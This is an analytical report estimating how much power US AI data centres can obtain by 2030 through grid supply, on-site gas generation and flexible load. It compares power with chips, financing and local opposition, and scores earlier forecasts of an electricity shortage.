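Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, showed how quickly a data centre can get power by generating it on site. Its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, faced a years-long wait for enough grid power. In June 2024 xAI began bringing in mobile gas generators from the supplier VoltaGrid, and the first chips were running by early September. By Thomas's count, the site had power about four months after work on it began. Thomas also says the same project would have waited until 2031 for a grid connection in Virginia, though waits there are unusually long.

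The turbines weren't well suited to the job because demand from the chips jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which strained the turbines' shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth out the demand. Some turbines ran without permits. xAI later obtained permits for some and stopped using others, according to The New York Times' *Why tech giants are ditching the power grid*. The site has since connected to the grid.

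xAI's Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border. Its power plant is across the border in Southaven, on the site of an old power station that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Putting the plant there moved air permitting from Shelby County, Tennessee, to Mississippi. Also in July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year.

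The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, disagreed and sued in April 2026. It alleges that xAI installed turbines at Southaven between August and December 2025 without the permits federal law requires. According to the complaint, the site had at least 27 turbines by April, which had a combined capacity of at least 495 MW and could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. In March, Mississippi had approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

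The court has sided with the NAACP twice. On 19 October it refused the US Justice Department's request to end the case (Jones (2026), *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, and that Mississippi's advice to xAI did not bind the court (Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes the ruling as a finding that the plant probably broke state air rules, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI is liable. Mississippi residents have brought a separate suit over generator noise at three of Musk's AI data centres, according to Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit*.

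Fines alone might not have changed xAI's decision. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of 27 turbines as one violation a day, the maximum fines would total about $1.2 billion a year. Thomas estimates that 495 MW of data centre capacity brings in $5 billion to $6 billion. An order to install pollution controls or switch off the turbines could matter more than fines.

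The two Colossus sites had 1,498 MW of gas turbines operating by mid-2026, about three-quarters of all the on-site capacity then running at US data centres. But other developers can't count on matching the Colossus schedule. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a federal rule from January 2026 confirms that the exemption for temporary machines covers engines but not large turbines. Even in the fastest states, a normal air permit can take a year or more.

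### Meta's dedicated gas plants

Meta is building several data centres with dedicated gas plants. In New Albany, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building two plants for a campus that Meta designed never to connect to the PJM grid. Thomas expected both plants, which total 400 MW, to be in service by the third quarter of 2026. In late November, Cleanview still listed one as under construction, now with 278 MW of equipment. Williams is building another 350 MW for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, due in mid-2027.

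In El Paso, Texas, Meta will use 813 small generators with a total capacity of 366 MW. They will run off-grid for five years and may then join the local utility's system. Together, the Ohio and El Paso projects come to about 1.1 GW.

Meta's largest gas project doesn't belong in that total because the estimate for gas on the grid already includes its output. Ontiveros and colleagues group the company's Louisiana campus with El Paso as a site built around dedicated gas, but Holbrook and colleagues point out that the utility Entergy owns the plants and delivers their power over the grid. Entergy's plans have grown from three gas plants to ten, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

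### What is running and what is only planned

Cleanview checks permits and satellite images to track on-site plants at US data centres:

| | June 2026 | October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 2.0 GW | About 4 GW |
| Under construction | 1.1 GW | About 4.4 GW |
| Permitted | 32.5 GW | – |
| Only announced | 53.3 GW | – |
| Total | About 90 GW | 127 GW |

The later figures for operating capacity and capacity under construction come from *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas reported in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. In June, Thomas had expected only 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of the year, so the industry exceeded that forecast two months early. Less than a tenth of the planned capacity is still either running or under construction.

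Newsroom America, also citing Cleanview, gives 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. The higher construction figure is hard to reconcile with Cleanview's list of manufacturers, where the top five have 4.3 GW under construction and no other maker has more than about 0.7 GW in total. The figure may be higher because it includes plants whose data centre is under construction but whose generators haven't arrived. Thomas's June report used both definitions, and the difference was large. It counted 7.8 GW due in 2027 as under construction by the looser definition.

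BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has counted an even larger total of 165 GW in proposed gas plants alongside US data centres. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) warns that this is not a forecast of construction. In March, BloombergNEF had counted only 2 GW of such plants operating worldwide (Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)).

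Air permits explain some of the gap between plans and construction. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year usually needs a long federal review. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a gas plant emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour crosses that limit at about 259 MW. Project Jupiter's developer first proposed two plants, each just under the limit, and the proposal drew 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew it and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less. In August the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit proceedings, and the gas pipeline is also late. Holbrook and colleagues don't expect the site to reach full power until mid-2028.

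Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) adds local opposition and doubts about reliability to the list of problems. Thomas estimates that the total at the end of 2027 will likely be between 5 and 13 GW, depending mostly on delays of this kind.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast

Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. On their construction path, the US would add about 185 GW of data centres from 2028 through 2030. Half of that is more than 90 GW, over 20 times the on-site power running today.

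Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of which buyers placed in the second quarter of 2026. This count is their best evidence, because orders are much stronger evidence than announcements. But they also report that some speculators have paid deposits for turbines without having a data centre to power, and that failed projects are reselling theirs. So a binding order makes it likely that somebody will get a turbine, but not that a particular data centre will run on it by 2030.

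Other forecasters expect less on-site power than SemiAnalysis does. S&P Global expects on-site plants to support 22 to 32 GW of data centre demand by the end of the decade, or 26% of new capacity in North America. Goldman Sachs predicts they will meet between a quarter and a third of added demand, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). SemiAnalysis's share is about twice as high, and its total in gigawatts is three or four times S&P's because it also expects far more data centres. The insurance broker Howden calculated that data centres would need about 110 GW of off-grid power in 2030 to keep their share of the grid at 5%, but Arshad reports that Howden considers this unlikely.

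SemiAnalysis sells its research to investors in this market, so a boom in on-site power makes that research more valuable. But the firm also has a reputation to protect, and it was right early about the shift to on-site gas, when many energy experts dismissed the idea. Its forecast for 2028 deserves to be taken seriously, but its figures for later years depend on its unusually high forecast of demand.

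### Flexible load and the Duke study

Grid operators build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of it sits unused the rest of the time. A data centre that cuts its draw during peak hours can use the spare capacity without new power plants.

A 2025 study from Duke University estimated how much room this creates. The researchers took records of hourly demand on US grids and added a constant new load. Whenever the total would exceed the peak that the grid already serves, they assumed that the new load would cut back by the difference:

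cut in any hour = existing demand + new load − peak the grid can serve (or zero, if that is negative)

They then found the largest new load that would have to cut no more than a set share of its yearly electricity use. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW, and existing demand exceeds 90 GW for only 50 hours a year, averaging 94 GW in those hours. A new 10 GW load would have to cut its use by an average of 4 GW for those 50 hours, or 200 GWh in total. That is 0.23% of the 87,600 GWh it would otherwise use in a year.

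Epoch AI reports that the study found room across the country for 76 GW of new load if that load cuts its yearly electricity use by 0.25%, and for 126 GW if it cuts its use by 1%. The 0.25% equals about 22 hours at full power, but the cuts would be spread over about 85 hours, so the average cut would be about a quarter of the load.

These figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts. The study leaves out transmission limits, and a grid can have plenty of spare generation but no line that can carry it to the data centre. It also assumes the grid can meet its past peak demand at any hour, although owners shut plants for repairs in spring and autumn, when demand is low. New factories and electric vehicles will use some of the same spare capacity. Epoch AI thinks the estimates may be too optimistic, mainly because nobody has tried flexible demand on anything like this scale.

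Flexibility also doesn't remove the wait for a local connection. A data centre that switches off on the hottest afternoons still needs a substation and transformers for the rest of the year.

### Trials, agreements and objections

Few data centres adjust their demand to suit the grid, but the practice is growing. Google has agreed with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to reduce its data centres' demand when the grid is short. EPRI started a project in 2024 to test flexible data centres in real electricity markets, and the startup Emerald AI is working with Oracle and Nvidia on software to make data centres flexible. Large training runs already stop and restart when chips fail, so pausing them is technically possible. Companies are willing to try this, but these efforts add up to far less than 76 GW.

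Texas has gone further by writing flexibility into its rules. A 2025 state law lets ERCOT disconnect data centres and other loads above 75 MW during emergencies. Rules that took effect in July 2026 let a site connect at its full size before the transmission lines are ready for it, if ERCOT can order it to cut back. In ERCOT's example, a 150 MW load drops to 100 MW when lines are congested. Under another option, a 1,000 MW site with its own power plant can limit its grid draw to 100 MW. The other 900 MW should be counted as on-site power.

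Some Texas data centres are connecting directly to existing power plants. Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2.9 GW of such projects. These projects may get power sooner, but they add nothing to total supply because the plants were already serving the grid.

PJM met opposition when it proposed that data centres could avoid paying for capacity if they agreed to be cut off first when power ran short, and that it would make this compulsory if too few volunteered. Data centre companies objected that they would get worse service than existing customers, who had no such obligation. Utilities argued that PJM had no authority to create what amounted to a new class of retail service. Epoch AI fairly treats these as objections to one proposal rather than to flexibility in general. But FERC later rejected most of PJM's plan for cutting off large loads, which shows how slowly the rules can change. Ontiveros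 and colleagues accept that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they are cautious about the near term because the rules can be slow to change.

### Why lower uptime helps both routes

Data centres traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The US grid averages about 99.93%, so operators added batteries and diesel generators to close the gap. AI companies now accept less reliable power. Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's new AI data centres have no backup generators and target only 99%, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year.

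A lower reliability target reduces the number of spare machines needed for on-site power. Suppose a data centre needs ten engines running, and each is available 91% of the time, which matches the 8,000 running hours a year that Holbrook and colleagues use to illustrate maintenance schedules. If breakdowns are independent, the site needs 17 engines to have full power 99.99% of the time but only 14 for 99%. At the lower target, the same equipment can therefore serve about a fifth more data centres.

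The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants are typically down for a third or more of the year. If that applied to these engines, the site would need more than 20 of them even for 99%. Developers evidently expect fewer outages. OpenAI's Frontier campus in Texas plans 2.58 GW of engines for a load of nearly 2 GW (1.4 GW of computing equipment plus cooling and losses), which leaves only about 30% to spare. Spare engines wouldn't help if the gas pipeline failed, and a second pipeline or stored fuel costs extra.

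A data centre that can tolerate 88 hours without power can easily act as flexible load and take a partial cut for 85 hours. But ordinary faults will also count against those 88 hours, and giving up 1% of its electricity, as in the Duke study's 126 GW case, would use up the whole allowance. Customers may also tolerate less downtime if power becomes easier to get, since Ontiveros and colleagues think they accept lower uptime partly because they have no alternative.

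### How much each route could add by 2030

The 75 GW of equipment orders is the best starting point for estimating on-site power. The low estimate assumes that 40% of it is running by the end of 2030. The high estimate assumes that buyers order another 50 GW in time and that 80% of the total is running by then. Both estimates also allow for spare machines.

The last step subtracts power that the previous section already counted. This includes power from large turbines that could have supplied the grid, and from sites that will have switched to a grid connection by 2030.

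| On-site generation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment ordered | 75 GW | 125 GW |
| Running by the end of 2030 | 30 GW | 100 GW |
| Load served after spare machines | 21 GW (÷ 1.4) | 83 GW (÷ 1.2) |
| Not counted elsewhere | 15 GW (70%) | About 70 GW (85%) |

Both estimates for flexible load start from the Duke study's 76 GW. The low estimate assumes that transmission and other limits leave 40% of it usable, and that AI data centres take up a fifth of that by 2030, which gives 6 GW. The high estimate assumes 80% and about two-thirds, which gives 40 GW. These shares are judgements, since there is almost no record to base them on. Both estimates exclude data centres that respond to shortages by starting generators already counted as on-site power. They also exclude the 30 GW that grids could serve by accepting smaller reserves, because it would draw on much of the same spare capacity.

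| AI capacity with power by the end of 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supply from the grid | 38 GW | 135 GW |
| On-site generation | 15 GW | 70 GW |
| Flexible load | 6 GW | 40 GW |
| Total | 59 GW | 245 GW |
| Compared with the 100 GW case | 41 GW short | 145 GW to spare |
| Compared with the 250 GW case | 191 GW short | 5 GW short |

The high total is very unlikely, because it needs all three sources to do well at once while they compete for the same transformers, electricians and gas. The lower test case would need only 30 GW from on-site plants and flexible load combined if the grid supplied about 70 GW, as in the previous section's middle path. S&P forecasts 22 to 32 GW from on-site power alone.

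## Comparing electricity with chips, money and local consent

The estimates so far suggest the US will have power for 59 to 245 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2030. Electricity will limit AI scaling only if companies can get the chips, money and permission to build more data centres than that power can supply.

### The price test

One way to look for a binding constraint is to ask how much more buyers would pay for an input. Epoch AI estimates that companies could afford to pay three times as much for power, since that would add only about 18% to the combined cost of chips and power. The total cost of the data centre would rise by a smaller percentage, because it also includes buildings and networks.

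Rental prices suggest that chip owners could afford much more expensive power. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel puts the full cost of running an Nvidia H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. He estimates that doubling the price of power would add about $0.10. Some AI companies were then signing H100 contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. At that rent, an owner could pay about eleven times the current price of power before losing money.

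AI companies would pay far more for power than they do now, but they may not be able to get it in time. If a turbine factory has sold its output until 2029, a higher bid only takes a turbine from another buyer. It may persuade the manufacturer to expand, but a new production line takes years to build. A developer also can't legally pay officials to grant an air permit.

An input can limit AI scaling even if it accounts for a small share of the cost, and chipmaking equipment may be an example. Patel estimates that 1 GW of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, and that making its chips takes about $1.2 billion of the most advanced lithography machines, equal to 2.4% of that cost. He still expects these machines to be the main limit on AI computing by the end of the decade.

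How much an input limits scaling depends on how soon extra money brings extra supply and whether buyers can use something else instead. For power, developers can choose among several kinds of on-site generator. Patel calculates that a plant costing $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500 would add only a few cents to the hourly cost of a GPU. By contrast, only one company makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips.

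The test also depends on how expensive chips are. Nvidia keeps more than 70% of its chip revenue as gross margin. Patel thinks energy could reach 30% of a cluster's cost if companies switched to cheaper chips. Tripling the price of power would then raise the cluster's total cost by 60%.

### Chips

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest parts of a chip onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Patel works out how many machines AI needs:

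- Making 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 of memory.
- Each advanced logic wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so it manages about 590,000 passes a year.
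- Producing 1 GW of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

ASML makes about 70 machines a year, and Patel expects it to make slightly more than 100 by 2030. With the 250 to 300 already in use, the world would have about 700, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if factories used them for nothing else. (These gigawatts cover computing equipment only, so cooling and losses come on top.)

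That ceiling is too high to rule out either test case. From 2026 to 2030, the available machines could make chips for a total of nearly 700 GW of computing equipment. AI uses perhaps a quarter to a third of the machines' time in 2026. If that share rises to half and half of the AI chips go to the US, US data centres would gain roughly 220 to 245 GW, including cooling and losses, which is close to the higher test case of 250 GW.

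Electricity would probably stop growth before that, since the 245 GW estimate for power requires every source to do well at once. Patel reaches the opposite conclusion because he expects on-site plants to supply hundreds of gigawatts. This is the weakest part of his case, since only about 4 GW of on-site capacity was running at US data centres in autumn 2026. He adds that batteries could free another 200 GW on the grid, though he admits that the rules make this difficult.

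Patel's argument is stronger for 2026 and 2027, when he expects the main limit to be clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built a data centre in eight months. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so he expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. He estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

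Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives a similar account in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory makers want to expand but lack clean rooms, and the few companies that can build them have no free capacity. Heim adds that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, hesitates to expand because it would risk ruin if it built factories that stood partly empty. Turbine makers, after a decade of flat sales, were just as sceptical when AI companies asked for several times their output.

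AI companies can partly overcome the memory shortage by outbidding other customers. Phones, PCs and other consumer devices still use more than half of the world's memory, and Patel expects phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026 as memory prices rise. AI companies have less room to outbid others for advanced logic chips because Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer.

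Chip output is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. With output rising at this pace, a chip shortage can slow growth without coming close to stopping it.

### Money

At $30 billion to $37 billion per gigawatt, reaching the lower test case of 100 GW would cost roughly $500 billion to $600 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. Reaching the higher one of 250 GW would cost $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion a year. The largest technology companies are spending roughly $700 billion worldwide in 2026, so they could reach 100 GW by continuing at about that rate. Reaching 250 GW would take at least twice that much a year for five years.

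Frontier developers earn far less than this, so others have to pay for most of the construction in advance. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines whether lenders will limit AI scaling. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

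| What the debt pays for | Amount | Interest rate | Who covers losses if payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs, safest loans | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Broadcom |
| TPUs, main loans | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| TPUs, riskiest loans | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Nobody |
| Data centres at five sites | $15.2 billion | 7.75% at the Lake Mariner site | Google, in part |

A separate company borrows the money for the TPUs, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans with interest. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the TPUs sold, and then covers the remaining losses on the protected loans, up to $29 billion.

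Lenders charged only 2.75 percentage points more on the unprotected $4.5 billion than on the main loans, which is the best evidence that they trust Anthropic itself. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be what limits frontier computing in the near term.

That is a reasonable reading of early 2026, but the arrangement has a weakness because Broadcom and Google, which guarantee most of the debt, both profit from selling or deploying TPUs. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying just as the machines lost their value and Broadcom's own sales fell. The lenders also hope to repeat the deal for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would require nearly $700 billion of debt.

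Investors can also change their minds quickly. In late 2025 they doubted that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered, and the shares of its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell. Patel says suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months, until it raised enough money to reassure them. Ruppel (2026), in the industry newsletter *Digital Power Digest*, reports that by August 2026 Nvidia was helping to arrange support for as much as $500 billion of investment in computing. AI shares fell sharply that autumn.

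A shortage of money can appear within weeks, while a shortage of turbines takes years to develop or disappear. If lenders withdrew in 2027, electricity would look plentiful and forecasts of a supply cap would seem to have failed, but for a reason unrelated to the grid.

### Local consent

Local opposition can stop a project that has chips, money and power. It was directly linked to most of the cancellations and long delays that Goldman Sachs counted in 2026. Ruppel lists public backlash and new rules in Pennsylvania alongside grid strain as limits on the industry.

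Some local governments respond with a moratorium, a temporary halt to new permits. A moratorium blocks every project in its area, including those with their own generators, but doesn't apply in neighbouring counties. Developers therefore relocate data centres more often than they cancel them, unless the neighbouring counties also adopt moratoriums. Patel is not very worried about permits because the US has 50 states, and he expects developers to find places in Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico that want the work. But moving may delay a project by a year or more, because the developer needs new land and a new grid connection.

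Developers could afford to compensate residents generously. 1% of the cost of a $30 billion data centre would give each of a county's 50,000 households $6,000. But money won't satisfy everyone who objects to noise or exhaust fumes, and residents may doubt that the promised benefits will last.

Building an on-site gas plant to avoid the grid can increase local opposition, because the plant adds noise and pollution that a grid connection would not. Project Jupiter in New Mexico and xAI in Mississippi both faced this opposition. A developer may save two years by not waiting for a grid connection but lose some of that time to lawsuits.

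The November 2026 elections are weak evidence about local consent, because voters choose candidates for many reasons and state and local officials issue most of the permits. New moratoria or permit rules in 2027 would show more clearly whether opposition had become firmer.

### China has the power but not the chips

China has plenty of electricity, so if power were the main limit everywhere, it should have the largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of the country's biggest, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

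Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use. They took blurred fans and water vapour as signs that a building was running, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips it contained. Their estimate has a wide 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

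Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 MW, or about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. By Patel's figures, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws 120 to 140 kW. It does the work of about 180 H100s, so it uses about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent. Huawei's chips therefore use nearly three times as much power for the same computing. But even if Horinger used the same power for Nvidia chips, it would have only about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity, because the site is smaller.

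China could power larger sites, but Huawei doesn't have enough chips to fill many of them. Horinger had already used about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main model, sold by the end of March 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's main limit is high-bandwidth memory, and that by 2028 its chips' weaker performance will matter more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

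Cheap power makes up for some of this. Trivium China (2025) describes subsidies that cut some large data centres' energy bills by up to half, after technology companies complained about the cost of running less efficient Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans a site of roughly 1 GW in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). At Horinger's efficiency, 1 GW of computing equipment would contain more than 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, about two-thirds of all those sold by March 2026. Newer chips should reduce that number, but DeepSeek will find the chips harder to get than the power.

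Comparing the largest sites, which gives a ratio of fourteen to one, exaggerates the gap between the US and China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's experience shows that abundant electricity isn't enough without chips, but it is little help in judging whether power limits the US, where companies have the chips and could still run out of electricity.

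### What the computing shortage of 2026 reveals

In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude complained that they were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic had tightened its limits at peak hours and blocked some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic also scheduled model training around the busiest hours.

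Rents for older chips rose too, which is unusual. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, and Patel estimates that better chips should have pushed that down to around $1 by 2026. Instead, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 for mid-October, more than a third above the 2024 level. Advertised prices were higher, at $3.53, so the size of the rise depends on the measure.

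These prices show that working computers were scarce, but not which input was missing. A rented H100 already has a building, a grid connection and cooling. Its rent will rise if factories can't make enough new chips or if new chips are waiting for power.

Some of the scarcity came from one company's caution. Patel says Anthropic deliberately ordered less computing than it might need because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue disappointed. OpenAI signed larger contracts, and when Anthropic capped usage, OpenAI promised to double its own usage limits. Anthropic has since raised its spending on computing and infrastructure to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing lies outside the leading developers, so Anthropic can buy capacity that other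 companies would have used.

Demand was also growing faster than suppliers could add capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the world's capacity to run models with the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that they process. Capacity for a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about 10-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would vanish in 18 months. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that process those tokens, and higher prices would push many users towards smaller ones. But the gap is wide enough that computing could be scarce even if power, chips and buildings all arrived on schedule.

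By late November it was less clear whether chips were still scarce. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rents rising for three of the four Nvidia chips it tracks in the week to 28 November. A few weeks of mixed prices can't establish that the shortage is over.

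### How to tell which limit binds

Unsold or idle equipment is more informative than rent alone, and the combination of the two is better still:

| What is short | New chips | Buildings with power | Rent for working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sold out | Partly empty | Rising |
| Power | In storage | Full | Rising |
| Permission to build | In storage | Full | Rising |
| Money | Unsold | Partly empty or unfinished | Rising if users still want more |
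| Demand for AI | Unsold | Partly empty | Falling |

A shortage of power and a shortage of permission look the same in the table, so telling them apart requires examining the delayed sites. A finished building waiting for a substation lacks power, while an empty field with a signed electricity contract and a lawsuit lacks permission.

Unsold servers and falling rents together would suggest weak demand for at least some kinds of server, not a lack of power. If rents were rising while servers went unsold, a lack of power would be the more likely cause.

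The main constraint can differ between companies in the same year. Microsoft has reported having chips that it couldn't plug in, while Patel says Google couldn't get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centres and had to install Nvidia's GPUs instead. The constraint can also differ between regions. A data centre in Northern Virginia may wait for a grid connection while one in Inner Mongolia waits for chips.

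The main limit also changes from year to year. Packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a finished AI chip, was the main complaint a few years ago, and power replaced it in 2025. New memory factories should start to relieve the chip shortage from late 2027 or 2028, but most of the gas plants developers are now ordering won't run until 2029 or later. Electricity is therefore most likely to become the main limit in the US in 2028 and 2029. If it does, new chips should be sitting in storage while rents for chips already in use keep rising.

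## Scoring the warnings made about AI and electricity since 2023

Electricity is most likely to limit US AI growth in 2028 and 2029, but people have been predicting a shortage for years, and some of their deadlines have passed. Most of the well-known warnings are hard to score because they lack either a deadline or an observable outcome.

### Warnings from people in the industry

In early 2024, Elon Musk told a conference held by the engineering company Bosch that the next shortage would be electricity, and that within a year companies wouldn't find enough to run all their chips. Taken literally, this came true, because Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in, but even one warehouse of idle chips would make the prediction correct. If Musk meant that a lack of power would stop growth, he was wrong. Grid power supplied to US data centres, including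 cryptocurrency mines, rose 25% in 2025 to 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global, which had forecast only 58 GW that June. Musk's own company, xAI, worked around a lack of power in Memphis within months.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in April 2024 that AI companies would run into energy limits before they ran out of money to invest. He noted that nobody had yet built a 1 GW training cluster, and said companies would build larger ones if they could get the energy. He did not say when or at what level growth would stop, so the warning is too vague to score.

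Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made more specific forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He called power probably the biggest constraint on supply and expected the largest training clusters to need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. He argued that America could supply even the largest cluster with natural gas if it relaxed its own rules, though people often cite the essays as a prediction that the country will run out of power. His forecast for 2026 was accurate, since an Amazon site in Indiana passed 1 GW that March. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would reach roughly 10 GW around the end of 2028. So far, power hasn't kept the largest sites from growing on his schedule, though 100 GW at one site by 2030 looks out of reach.

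In November 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, partly because of its cheaper energy. Huang didn't say what winning would mean or when it would happen, so his forecast can't be scored either. He also had a commercial reason to stress China's strength, because Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips there.

### Gartner's 40%

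The forecast that looks most precise came from Gartner (2024), a technology research and advisory firm, which predicted that a lack of power would leave 40% of existing AI data centres "operationally constrained" by 2027. That phrase could describe a site that occasionally slows its chips or one that can't open its second building, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Nobody publishes a count of constrained data centres, so the forecast may be impossible to score even after the deadline.

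Gartner also predicted that shortages would limit the growth of new data centres from 2026. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add 21 GW this year, so growth doesn't look very limited. But Gartner could reply that companies would have added 30 GW if they could have got the power.

Gartner's later estimates are far below the demand forecast behind the warning. It originally expected AI servers to need 500 TWh a year in 2027, or 2.6 times the 2023 level, which implies about 190 TWh in 2023. A year later, Gartner (2025) estimated that AI servers would use only 93 TWh in 2025 and 432 TWh in 2030. A constant growth rate between those two figures gives about 170 TWh in 2027, a third of the original forecast. The definitions must differ, since AI's electricity use didn't halve between 2023 and 2025. Even so, Gartner seems to have stopped forecasting much of the demand that was supposed to cause the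 shortage.

### A halt by 2030

*Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) cited a Gartner report in June 2026 for the idea that growth could halt by 2030. In November, TechRadar published a stronger version, opening with the statement that data centres' demand for power was "outstripping current capacity by ten times". If that were true, nine-tenths of the demand would be unmet.

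The figure almost certainly comes from Howden's comparison of growth rates, which *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* (Lisay, 2026) reported on the same day. TechRadar presented a ratio between two growth rates as a ratio between demand and supply.

Even Howden's figure of 19% annual growth for data centres, which Arshad describes as the average since 2000, is doubtful if it is meant to cover all data centres. Growing 19% a year for 25 years would multiply the starting figure by 77. Berkeley Lab's studies suggest that US data centres used a little under 30 TWh in 2000 and about 234 TWh in 2025, an eightfold rise, or about 9% a year. Howden may have measured something narrower, such as the capacity of large commercial sites.

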